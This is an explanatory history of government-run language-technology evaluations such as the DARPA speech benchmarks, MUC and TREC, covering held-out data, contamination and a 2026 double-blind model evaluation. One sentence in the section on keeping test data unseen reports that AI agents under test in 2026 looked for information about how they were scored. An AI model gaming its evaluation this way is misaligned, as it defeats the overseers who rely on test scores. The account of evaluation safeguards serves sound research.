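# Government-run evaluations in language technology: TIPSTER, TREC, the Message Understanding Conferences and the NIST speech tests

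## Why the US government began testing language technology

Language technology covers computer programs that transcribe speech, translate, search large collections of documents, or pick facts out of text. From the mid-1980s, US government agencies organised much of the research in this field around public tests. An agency set a problem, every team received the same data, and a neutral body scored the systems' output. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for most of the early tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, ran or scored most of them. The best known are the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), on extracting facts from text; the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), on search, which grew out of a DARPA text programme called TIPSTER; and NIST's long series of speech tests.

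Many fields of computing now work this way by default, but in the mid-1980s the idea was new to a lot of language researchers. DARPA adopted it because many of the people who controlled funding had stopped believing what researchers told them.

### Pierce's two attacks

Much of that distrust goes back to John Pierce, a senior manager at AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, where his teams had invented the transistor and designed the first communications satellite. In 1966 he led the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed machine translation for the US government. According to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), the committee found that others had overestimated the demand for translation and that the country had enough human translators to meet it. Readers took longer over machine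 output and understood less of it. Paying people to correct the output did not solve these problems, and made it more expensive than ordinary human translation. The committee was willing to support computational linguistics as a science, but did not expect such work to improve machine translation. It wanted the money spent on tools for human translators and ways of measuring translation quality. US research on machine translation then nearly stopped for more than a decade.

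Three years later Pierce turned to speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". A Japanese retrospective of the same name (Furui, 2019) summarises his argument. People take in surprisingly little of the sound of other people's speech and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A machine that recognised general speech would therefore need roughly the intelligence and language knowledge of a native speaker, and Pierce saw no such machine coming. Recognisers for narrow purposes could do very little, and he doubted that anyone needed them, since keyboards and punched cards worked well.

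Pierce also complained in the letter about how the researchers worked. He said they built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. He also accused the field of promoting itself with glamour and deceit, which he thought blinded the people taking the money as much as the people giving it. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research. According to Furui, the work resumed only some years later, when a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT took it up.

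The first complaint was a prediction, so a funding agency could only wait to see whether it came true. It could act on the second by changing what it asked of the people it funded.

### The speech understanding programme, 1971 to 1976

DARPA did not follow Pierce's advice at first. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, started a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1999 history of federal support for the field from National Academies Press, gives the budget as $3 million a year and says Roberts meant to follow the programme with another five years. Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers called for one that could handle 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people talking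 about a restricted subject.

They also set numerical targets, which was unusual. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the requirements: connected speech from many speakers, a vocabulary of 1,000 words, semantic errors below 10%, and processing within a few times the length of the speech on a fast computer of the day. A semantic error meant that the system got the request wrong, so a mistake in a small word didn't count if the request came out the same.

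By September 1976 one system, Harpy, had beaten these targets. Built by Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, it handled 1,011 words from male and female speakers with 5% semantic errors, and ran about ten times faster than required. Before processing any speech, the program merged the grammar and the pronunciations of every word into a single network of 15,000 points, in which each complete path was a sentence the grammar allowed. To recognize speech, it then searched for the path that best fitted the sound, dropping unpromising ones along the way.

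Nobody could reliably say how much better Harpy was than systems from other laboratories, because those systems had been built for different subjects, with different grammars and speakers. Harpy took requests for documents, using a grammar that allowed an average of 33 possible next words at each point in a sentence. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), answered questions about travel planning, and its grammar allowed an average of 196. HWIM misunderstood 56% of its test sentences. Some of the gap between HWIM and Harpy surely came from HWIM's harder task, but there was no agreed way to work out how much. The tests also differed in size. Harpy's results came from 184 sentences spoken by five people, while those for Hearsay-II, the other Carnegie Mellon system, came from 22 sentences spoken by one man.

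Accounts differ on whether the programme succeeded. Reddy calls it one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. According to the National Academies Press history, Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but DARPA had not worked out the details of testing at the outset, and some researchers, including DARPA's own managers, believed that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years. Mark Liberman, a linguist who has taken part in DARPA's language programmes since the mid-1980s, treats the period as part of a much larger failure in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). He argues that AI built from facts and logical rules was a sensible idea that did not work, and that after about three decades most leaders in government and industry dismissed the whole enterprise as a failure.

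Reddy is right that Harpy beat the targets the advisers set. Liberman's explanation fits Harpy only in part. People wrote its grammar by hand, but much of its design came from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system that treated recognition as a search through a statistical model. Still, beating the targets proved less than it seems to, because a tight grammar made recognizing 1,000 words far easier than it sounds. Reddy conceded that Harpy's design needed a lot of memory and did not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words, which is about the size Roberts had originally wanted. And because there was no test that everybody had accepted beforehand, a DARPA manager who doubted the result had little reason to reconsider.

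### How the money came back

DARPA spent little on speech recognition for most of the following decade, though IBM and other companies kept working on it. According to the National Academies Press history, large-scale funding returned in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, a military AI programme. Cieri and colleagues date the revival to about 1986, when a new DARPA speech recognition programme began. The early targets were again specific. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, they included real-time understanding of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place, and DARPA chose them with particular military applications in mind.

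The 1970s programme had ended despite its clear targets. The new one added an agreed way of checking whether targets were met. Liberman credits this to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. By Liberman's account, Wayne got funding restarted in 1986 by promising that a neutral agency would apply a well-defined measure to data that all the teams shared. Liberman thinks no other kind of programme could have won US funding at the time.

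It is hard to give Wayne all of the credit, because the testing began before his first listed term at DARPA. AI Magazine (2020) lists him as a programme manager there from 1988 to 1992 and from 2001 to 2005. Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held that February, names Commander Allen Sears as the manager of the speech programme. Sears closed the meeting by announcing that David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988, would manage performance evaluation and data collection. A Strategic Computing draft from December 1985 had already dealt with performance evaluation. Wayne had a long career in the defence and intelligence agencies and may well have pushed for the idea from another post. He was also at DARPA when the method spread from speech to text.

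The design reads like a reply to Pierce's letter, and Liberman matches the two. The fixed measure and the neutral scorer protected sponsors against glamour and deceit. Teams also had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another when the results came out, so that somebody would learn something. The abstract of a talk by Liberman at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, AAAS (2011), dates this approach to 1987 and describes its original purpose as guarding against fraud. Many people disliked this approach. Sceptics of Pierce's school objected that measuring would not turn water into gasoline, and researchers complained that the constant tests put them back in first grade. But sponsors could now follow error rates from one year to the next, which gave them a reason to keep funding the work. A later section takes up the harder question of whether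 the tests also caused the progress.

Some of the testing method came from work on commercial products. In 1981 George Doddington and Thomas Schalk of Texas Instruments compared commercial speech recognisers by running them on the same recordings, so that differences in score reflected the machines and not the speakers. Pallett then used the company's 20-word recordings in a benchmark he presented at the 1986 workshop. His 1985 paper, "Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers", had already outlined a general model for such tests. The plan for DARPA's first benchmark test followed that model, according to Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987).

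That first test was small. Carnegie Mellon and BBN each ran a system on 100 recorded sentences and on sentences that visiting speakers read aloud in the laboratory. NBS had picked two sets of 100 recordings, one for systems meant to work with any speaker and one for systems trained on the test speaker's voice. The scoring was not yet neutral, because each group could score its own output with its own software. NBS received the data for detailed analysis after the results meeting.

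Evaluation was less developed in research on written text. Palmer and Finin's *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* reports on a meeting of about 50 people in December 1988. It describes a field with little agreement about what to test systems on, in which even the groups that evaluated their work often just compared a system with its own earlier versions. At the meeting Beth Sundheim of the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory, proposed a test with 100 messages for building the systems and separate sets of 20 and 10 for scoring them. The test took place in June 1989 as the second Message Understanding Conference. It soon became clear that a system that covered 60% of the linguistic phenomena but coped with partial input could outscore one that covered 80% only under ideal conditions. Palmer and Finin thought such scoring was fair to end users, who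 care about answers, but less useful to developers trying to find out why a system had failed.

### The basic terms

A *shared task*, or common task, is a problem on which many teams work with the same data, rules and measure, so that anyone can compare their results. For the second Message Understanding Conference, for example, every team built its system from the same 100 messages and then had to extract the same kinds of facts from the same new messages. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a measure that people can keep using to score new systems, such as the 20-word recordings from Texas Instruments. An *evaluation campaign* is a series of shared-task rounds run by one organiser, usually yearly and each ending in a workshop. Before a test, the organiser publishes an *evaluation plan* that sets the rules.

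A system could memorise the examples used to build it, so its score on them would mean little. Organisers therefore divide the material into three sets. *Training data* are the examples from which a system learns or from which its developers build it. *Development data* are for trying out changes along the way. *Test data* are for the final score, and they are *held out* if the developers have not seen them while building the system. The designers of the 1987 speech collection, for instance, set aside about half of the recordings for training and split the rest into development and evaluation sets. Pallett's rules also barred the teams from tuning their systems to the test sentences.

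A *reference answer*, or answer key, is a human-made answer that the scorer compares with a system's output. Even a plain transcript requires decisions about what counts as a word. Under the 1987 conventions, HONG-KONG was one word, BERING STRAIT was two and the year 1987 was three, so a system that recognized "Hong Kong" correctly but printed it as two words would have lost marks. The usual score for speech is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

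Search and fact extraction need a different pair of measures, because a system decides for itself how much to return:

- *precision* = right items returned ÷ all items returned
- *recall* = right items returned ÷ all right items that exist

Suppose an archive holds 10 reports of ship collisions. A search system returns 8 documents, and 6 of them are about collisions. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Either number is easy to raise alone. Returning the whole archive would give perfect recall but very low precision, while returning a single correct report would give perfect precision but only 10% recall. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many such reports the archive holds, which is hard to establish when it contains hundreds of thousands of documents.

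### The main campaigns

The years below for NIST tests that began in 1996 or later come from NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007), which the agency last updated in March 2008. "From" marks a series that was still running then.

| Campaign | Years | Organiser | Main sponsor | Task | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech benchmark tests | 1987 to mid-1990s | NBS, later NIST | DARPA | Transcribe read sentences | Word error rate |
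| Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) | 1987–1998 | Naval Ocean Systems Center and its successors | DARPA | Extract facts from messages and news | Precision and recall |
| Air Travel Information System tests | 1990–1994 | NIST | DARPA | Answer spoken questions about flights | Share of wrong answers |
| Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) | from 1992 | NIST | NIST and DARPA | Find documents that answer a topic | Precision and recall, averaged over topics |
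| Speaker and language recognition | from 1996 | NIST | Defense Department | Decide who is speaking, or in which language | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms |
| Broadcast news recognition | 1996–1999 | NIST | DARPA | Transcribe news broadcasts | Word error rate |
| Conversational telephone recognition | 1997–2001 | NIST | Defense Department | Transcribe telephone calls | Word error rate |
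| Topic Detection and Tracking | 1998–2004 | NIST | DARPA | Group news stories by event | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms |
| Automatic Content Extraction | from 1999 | NIST | Defence and intelligence agencies | Find people, places, relations and events in text | Weighted value of correct items |
| Machine translation | from 2001 | NIST | DARPA | Translate news into English | Overlap with human translations |

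## How a campaign is run, from evaluation plan to workshop

The campaigns in the table tested very different abilities but followed a similar cycle. Sponsors and researchers agree on a task, somebody makes the data, and the teams receive test inputs and a deadline. A scorer marks what they send back, the teams dispute some of the marks, and everybody meets to compare methods. The 1992 speech tests based on the *Wall Street Journal* are a good example because the people who ran them wrote openly about what went wrong.

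### Agreeing on a task

Since 1987 DARPA's speech researchers had used a set of read sentences called Resource Management, which had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Doddington wrote in *CSR Corpus Development* that progress had made the set's limits "painfully obvious". The language was artificial, and systems never had to understand it. The newer Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task used spontaneous speech, but this cost too much to collect in the quantities needed to train recognisers.

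DARPA's coordinating committee for spoken language began discussing new material in early 1990, and a design committee led by Janet Baker of Dragon Systems followed. In *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus*, Paul and Baker (1992) report that a survey found DARPA's contractors had highly diverse and often opposing research interests. They call the final design a "heavily debated consensus" and praise the committee's members for overcoming pressure to support only their own research.

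Some committee members wanted the speakers to read punctuation aloud, because people who dictate usually say "comma" and "period". Others thought this artificial and hard on the speakers. The committee compromised by recording half the material each way, which doubled the number of test sets. It made other choices to save money. Most of the training data would be read speech, because the text can serve as the transcript, whereas spontaneous speech needs painstaking transcription. The *Wall Street Journal* was attractive partly because researchers already had about 50 million words of it in machine-readable form.

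The full plan called for more than 400 hours of recordings. That was too much to attempt at once, so participants at a meeting at MIT in August 1991 settled on a pilot of about 40 hours, with a first test the following February. In October a new coordinating committee took over, chaired by Doddington and with 12 members from 11 organisations. NIST had one seat, and most of the others belonged to laboratories that built speech recognisers. The committee met ten times in about four months, mostly by teleconference, and set procedures for transcription, microphones, delivery and scoring.

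The committee failed to agree on what data the teams could train on. Some members wanted no limits, so that teams could improve their systems with any data they could find. Others wanted every team to use the same training set, because otherwise nobody could tell how much of an improvement came from better methods. The committee could only list several "recommended" alternatives.

An evaluation plan is supposed to settle such questions before the test. Later campaigns also had teams agree to something close to a contract. The *Third DIHARD Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020) covered a test of software that works out who spoke when in a recording. Under the plan, teams used a NIST website to register, accept the terms, sign a data licence and upload their results.

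### Making the data

NIST, acting as DARPA's agent, hired Texas Instruments and the research institute SRI International to record the pilot, and MIT's computer science laboratory agreed to record a share. Together they recorded more than 80 hours, about twice as much as planned. NIST checked the transcripts and prepared the material for distribution on CD-ROM.

The designers divided the newspaper text before choosing sentences to record, reserving 90% for training, 5% for development and 5% for the final tests. They also removed paragraphs that would be hard to read aloud, including any with a sentence of more than 30 words or a word outside the 64,000 most common. The test sentences were therefore somewhat easier than the newspaper as a whole.

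Paul and Baker describe the division of the training data as an attempt to "share the shortage" among three research camps. Doddington's figures show how evenly it came out:

| Kind of system | Speakers | Training sentences per speaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for any speaker | 84 | about 86 | 7,240 |
| Trained on the test speaker | 12 | 600 | 7,200 |
| Trained on much more speech from the test speaker | 3 | 2,400 | 7,200 |

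For testing, there were 1,200 recordings for the systems meant to work with any speaker and 1,120 for the others.

### The dry run

A dry run is a rehearsal with real systems and real deadlines, but the scores are not official. Pallett (1992) describes a rushed one in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*. Four sites (Carnegie Mellon, Dragon Systems, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI) received part of the test material on two discs in January. They returned 22 sets of results, between one and ten per site. Because the committee had not fixed the conditions, few of the results were comparable, and only two test sets had results from more than one site.

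The teams complained that they had not had time to build proper systems. One described its results as "little more than pilot tests for debugging purposes." Pallett published only the best score on each test set, without saying whose it was.

The rehearsal also exposed a fault in NIST's scoring program, which mishandled left parentheses in the systems' output. The fault showed up because the sites had also scored their own results and got slightly different numbers. They knew the scoring methods well because the program was based on their own. According to Pallett, in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Texas Instruments and later Lincoln Laboratory gave their software to the National Bureau of Standards, which combined the features it liked best.

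### The official test

The official *Wall Street Journal* test followed in November, alongside a new round of the ATIS test:

| Step | *Wall Street Journal* dry run | *Wall Street Journal* official test | ATIS official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material sent out | 17 January 1992 | 20 October 1992 | 20 October 1992 |
| Results due | 17 February | 23 November | 16 November |
| First scores returned | 19 February | 2 December | 20 November |
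| Workshop | later in February | 20–22 January 1993 | 20–22 January 1993 |

This time every participant had to run a baseline test on the same set of sentences, with a 5,000-word vocabulary and the same simple statistical model of which word is likely to follow which. Teams could otherwise choose from 16 sets of test material. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1993) note in *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* that most sites reported on only one or two, which matched their own interests or the strengths of their methods. The baseline results are therefore the safest ones to use for comparing systems.

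DARPA's managers were unhappy that some teams had repeatedly declined to report results on material DARPA cared about, such as speech from a second, less favourable microphone. Teams also knew what kind of test material to expect, because they had similar development data. DARPA therefore asked NIST to run a "stress test" in early December. DARPA's contractors had to document and freeze their systems, then process 320 recordings without knowing what kind of speech they contained.

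The stress test recordings turned out to be a mixture of read sentences and spontaneous dictation, some made with the second microphone. The groups of recordings were so small that many comparisons between systems were inconclusive, and NIST excluded the test from the official results. The French laboratory LIMSI, which was taking part without DARPA funding, declined to take the stress test.

The next round dealt with the argument about training data. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) describes a "hub and spoke" design. Each site had to enter at least one of two hub tests, which included a condition with standard training data and a standard language model. Sites could also submit a less restricted version of their system. The spokes were optional tests of particular problems, such as background noise or non-native speakers.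 Nine sites entered the larger hub test, but no spoke had more than three participants, and one planned spoke had none.

I think the hub was the more important change because it gave both sides of the old argument something to measure. The spokes were useful for research, but they usually involved too few teams to show much about who was ahead.

### Disputes and the workshop

After the first ATIS scores came out in November 1992, teams could ask NIST to change the scoring of particular queries. They sent in 146 of these requests, called "bug reports", covering fewer than 100 distinct problems in a test of 1,002 queries. NIST and SRI judged the reports together and agreed with the team about two-thirds of the time. NIST then rescored the test with the corrected answers and reported the official results on 20 December, a month after the first scores.

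Most of the mistakes were ordinary human error, which Pallett and colleagues thought the organisers could reduce by "working less hectically" and checking the test material with software. Unclear speech was harder to deal with. When a speaker mumbled or broke off mid-word, the transcribers had to guess, and a system could lose marks for guessing differently. The *Wall Street Journal* test had similar problems with spontaneous speech, because nobody had reviewed the transcription rules for it beforehand.

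SRI was in an awkward position because it helped prepare the ATIS answers and judge complaints about them while also entering two systems of its own. This didn't obviously win it the test, since Carnegie Mellon had the lowest error rate on understanding typed queries. But a future organiser would do better to keep competitors off the appeals panel.

Before the January workshop, participants gave NIST written descriptions of their systems, which the organisers handed out at the meeting. Liberman links this duty to explain methods to Pierce's complaint. However, Pallett and colleagues say that detailed published information was unavailable for some of the systems.

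### Who paid, and who could overrule whom

In the 1992 *Wall Street Journal* tests, the roles divided roughly as follows:

| Role | Who filled it | Source of support | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | DARPA | Federal budget | Could request new tests and change scoring rules |
| Data producer | Texas Instruments, SRI and MIT | DARPA programme, with NIST contracts for the first two | Recorded speech to the committee's design |
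| Scorer | NIST | Interagency agreement with DARPA | Distributed test data and produced the official scores |
| Participants | Five DARPA contractors and LIMSI | DARPA for its contractors, other sources for LIMSI | Negotiated the rules through the committee |

NIST was independent of the competing teams but much less independent of the sponsor. *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement* (Pallett, 1993) lists running the tests "as required by the DARPA Program Manager and Coordinating Committee" among NIST's plans.

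Until the 1993 ATIS round, a wrong answer counted twice as heavily against a system as no answer, which gave systems a reason to stay silent when unsure. The programme manager at DARPA, then called ARPA, reconsidered the rule, and NIST began to count the two equally. Most developers responded by having their systems answer almost everything. The sponsor could therefore change how systems behaved without paying anyone to redesign them. NIST explained the change and reported the previous year's best results under the new rule, so readers could compare the two years.

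### The Linguistic Data Consortium

Each programme produced new recordings that someone had to store and distribute afterwards. DARPA's solution was the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), founded at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. According to the LDC's *LDC Timeline* (2013), DARPA supplied seed money on condition that the organisation become self-sustaining within five years. The National Science Foundation also gave it a grant (LDC, *About LDC*).

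Members of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) pay an annual fee to receive data. Cieri, Fiumara and colleagues (2020), in *A Progress Report on Activities at the Linguistic Data Consortium*, put the fee for a whole university at less than the price of a high-end laptop. Creating one of the datasets could cost ten to a thousand times as much. By early 2020 the LDC had released 841 datasets, more than half of them contributed by its members.

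The LDC soon began producing data as well as distributing it. SRI recorded the speech for the *Wall Street Journal* pilot under contract to NIST, but for the 1993 tests it worked under contract to the LDC. The LDC later competed to make data for DARPA programmes and supplied data for many of NIST's tests. It also started and organised the DIHARD campaign, for which NIST hosted the website.

A permanent archive lets researchers who never entered a campaign obtain old test material and compare a new method with earlier results, long after the programme that paid for the data has ended.

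### Why unfunded teams joined, and what they could say afterwards

DARPA's tests attracted "volunteers", teams that it did not fund. In 1993 these included groups from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Volunteers got common data, an outside score and a chance to hear how their rivals' systems worked. Some funding agencies outside the US also asked their laboratories to take the tests, according to *A Blueprint for a General Infrastructure for Natural Language Processing Systems Evaluation* (Blasband, Paroubek and colleagues, 1999).

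DARPA benefited too, because it could see how its contractors compared with the rest of the world. In 1993 LIMSI had the lowest error rate in the baseline condition of the larger hub test, though its lead over a Cambridge University system was not statistically significant. The volunteers in the ATIS tests generally did worse than the contractors, perhaps because they could put in less work. According to a talk abstract from the AAAS meeting, lowering the barriers to entry may have been one of the most important effects of common tasks. The foreign entries are consistent with that, though a team still needed enough money to build a system.

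TREC describes the exchange between participants as "something of a trade". Teams that register get the year's data and can read one another's papers at the November conference, months before the public can. TREC ranks the submissions, but it says that nobody can "win" and prohibits using the results in advertising, recruiting or publicity. The aim is to let companies and universities compare methods before anyone turns them into products.

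Despite the ban, TREC's *Call for Participation* for 2026 provides for NIST to publish every result it receives, with the name of the organisation that submitted it. Participants may also write about their work elsewhere, provided they make no advertising claims. A team can't hide a poor run after submitting it. But registered teams don't have to submit, so a team that expects to do badly can drop out beforehand.

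### How tasks come and go

Organisers need a way to end tasks as well as start them. DARPA's speech programme ran its final Resource Management test in September 1992, when the *Wall Street Journal* material was ready to replace it. The sponsor and the coordinating committee there could decide on such changes themselves.

TREC has a more formal procedure and divides its work into "tracks", each with its own search problem, data and volunteer coordinators. In 2026 it had seven tracks, on subjects such as answering questions about videos and generating reports from news. Three were new, including one that tests whether language models can judge search results as people do.

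No track continues automatically. To run in 2027, every current track had to submit a new proposal of at most four pages by 27 September 2026 and compete with proposals for new tracks (TREC, 2026). Proposers had to describe the task, the documents, how they would judge the results and what they expected to learn. The programme committee's criteria include a strong advocate willing to coordinate the track, enough interested researchers, suitable data and assessors, and a good fit with the other tracks. TREC warns that accepting a new track will generally mean ending an old one.

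This forces coordinators to explain every year why their task is still worth running. It also takes up their time, and a useful track could presumably disappear because nobody volunteers to lead it. Money is another constraint. NIST tries to provide human assessors for as many tracks as it can, but each proposal for 2027 had to include a plan for writing topics and judging results without NIST's resources.

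Coordinators who want to use automatic scoring must explain how they will check it. TREC does not accept agreement with its past rankings as sufficient proof, because other researchers will go on citing the scores for years.

### The same cycle in Europe, Japan and India

In 1999, Blasband and colleagues contrasted the American and European models. The US government strongly influenced the campaigns but gave them plenty of money and a lasting infrastructure. European campaigns drew smaller sums from many national and EU sources, and often didn't last as long. One French-language programme spent about €2 million over four years on six tasks, or roughly €167,000 for each task in each two-year campaign. That money went to the evaluators and the data providers. Participants received only a token subsidy towards travel and adapting their systems, and had to fund the research itself from other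 sources.

CLEF, Europe's main campaign for search and related technology, describes itself as a self-organised body. Researchers propose "labs", which resemble TREC's tracks, and CLEF's *Call for Lab Proposals* for 2026 asks them to explain who will create the data and judge the results. The organisers of an existing lab must also report how many teams took part before and explain why another edition is needed. Lab organisers therefore do much of the work, and TREC's rule about judging plans also shifts work to organisers. Proposals were due in July 2025, for tests the following spring and a conference in September 2026.

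In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics has run NTCIR since 1998 on an 18-month cycle. NTCIR's *The 19th NII Testbeds and Community for Information Access Research* lists 14 tasks for the current round, six core and eight pilot. The pilot tasks let organisers try out new ideas without treating them as established tests. The schedule keeps the old sequence of a dry run followed by a formal run, with results returned in August and the conference in Tokyo on 8–10 December 2026.

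India's counterpart is FIRE, the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation, which also hosts shared tasks for the wider research community. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) groups it with TREC, CLEF and NTCIR as campaigns that search researchers know and trust, but cautions that people outside the field may not.

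## Keeping the test data unseen

The results of these evaluations would have meant little if the teams had already seen the test data. A test score is an estimate of how well a system would do on new material, and a system can do well on familiar material even if it is very bad at the task.

### How familiar test data inflate a score

The most direct way to compromise a test is to train on it. This can be hard to detect, because one can't tell from a score of 85% how many of the points came from memory.

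Repeated scoring can inflate a result even if the developers never see the test items. Suppose a system would get 80% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 400 questions, luck alone typically moves its score by about 2 points in either direction. Now suppose a team enters ten equally good versions, each tested on its own 400 questions, and reports only the best result. On average that result will be about 83%, though the system has not improved. When versions are tested on the same questions, their scores tend to vary together, so the gain is usually smaller. But a team that keeps every change that raised its score and drops every change that lowered it repeats this selection with each change.

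Training and test data can also overlap by accident, especially with language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawlers pick up the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions, and some developers add test items on purpose. Deleting exact copies from the training data does not remove paraphrases and translations.

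Keeping test data secret prevents teams from training on it, but does little to stop them from tuning their systems to it if they can submit as often as they like. The campaigns therefore combined several safeguards.

### New questions, few runs and late answers

The simplest defence is to use new test material each time. One example is TRECVID, which NIST started in 2001 to do for video what TREC does for text. In its main search task, systems look for short clips that match a written query, such as "a bald man with glasses". NIST planned 20 to 30 new queries for each year.

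Organisers can also use test material from a later period than the training data, so that no system can have memorised it. This works only if the content is new, not just the file. For a genome test described below, NIST (2026) made 10,000 images in April 2026, months after the release of the first model it tested. That model cannot have trained on the images, but its training data might have included the same DNA data in another form.

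Run limits make it harder for groups to tune their systems to the test data. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (Awad, Curtis and colleagues, 2023) describes a limit of four runs for each type of submission, such as fully automatic or manually assisted, with a few extra runs for special cases. Seven groups submitted 61 runs. The limit lets a group compare a few designs without giving it enough attempts to climb the rankings by trial and error.

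The teams also got no scores until they had submitted their runs, because the answers did not exist yet. NIST's assessors produced the answers afterward by judging 148,234 of the clips that the systems had returned for 30 queries, so no answer key could leak beforehand.

The test videos were much less secret. Teams had all 1,300 hours, taken from the public website Vimeo, and the rules only barred teams from training on them. If a team used a model trained on large amounts of web video, the training data might have included some of the clips without the team knowing.

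### Progress sets

New questions make it hard to measure progress. In 2019 TRECVID changed both its videos and its queries, so a better score than in 2018 could have meant only that the test was easier. According to *TRECVID 2019* (2020), it also introduced a progress set that year, made up of 20 queries that would stay the same for three years. Teams ran their systems on these as well as the new queries.

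NIST collected the 2019 results for these queries but did not score them that year. According to *TRECVID 2020* (2021), NIST scored ten of the queries in 2020, for both years' systems, and left the other ten for 2021, when it could compare all three years. Teams can start tuning their systems to a query once its scores are published. Holding back half of the set prevented this for ten queries until 2021, though ten is a small number for judging a year's progress.

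NIST repeated the scheme from 2022, probably until 2024. Its *Overview* of the 2024 task gives that end date. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* gives 2025 instead, but *Exploiting Temporal and Semantic Diversity*, a report by Doan, Tran and colleagues on taking part in 2025, says there was no progress task that year. NIST listed the queries in its yearly overviews and withheld only the answers, so a determined team could have searched the videos by hand.

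In 2025 the main task did something similar by reusing all 20 of the previous year's queries. Doan and colleagues say the organisers had not released the 2024 answers. Awad's *TREC 2025 Ad-hoc Video Search (AVS) Track Overview* reports that twelve of the 2025 systems beat the best 2024 systems on those answers. The teams had a year to think about the queries, which surely helped. But the 2024 answers came from clips that the 2024 systems had found, which put newer systems at a disadvantage if they found different ones. Most runs scored higher once assessors had added more than 109,000 judgments, so some of the improvement was probably real.

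### Sending the software to the data

An organiser can also sequester the data, which means withholding the test inputs as well as the answers. Teams submit their software, and the organiser runs it on data they never receive and sends back a score. NIST's tests of software that spots activities in surveillance video had both a "sequestered data" leaderboard and a "self-reported" one. For the self-reported leaderboard, TRECVID 2022 used the same 16 hours of video as two other competitions that year.

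Sequestering is awkward when the software is a commercial language model worth billions of dollars. The developer does not want to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. But if the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's computers instead, the developer could read them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this problem that Google DeepMind and several partners tried in August 2026.

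The pilot used an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose hardware can prove which code it is running. Google DeepMind and the evaluators first approved the code. The encrypted weights and test questions then went into the enclave, where the model produced its answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses.

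The 2026 pilot consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-government evaluator, used unreleased questions from a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI alone decrypted and graded its run. A 2024 trial by the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material, so neither side's secrets were at risk. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, but it ran on Google's cloud service, and the evaluators had to trust the hardware's proof.

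All these defences were designed to stop people from cheating. In 2026, AI agents under test looked for information about how they were scored, which the designers of the older secrecy rules had not anticipated.

### What happens with public benchmarks

Most well-known benchmarks for language models have few of these protections. Their creators put the questions and answers on the web so that anyone can use them, and developers train new models on text from the web. Developers can also test their models as often as they like and choose which scores to publish. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it.

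*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how bad this has become. It tested four base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) on 20 public benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a new question. The researchers let it keep writing after it answered and checked whether it wrote other test questions it had not been shown.

They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. They ignored differences in spacing and capitalization. They then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong. HumanEval, in the table below, is a widely used set of programming problems.

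| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score on the 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

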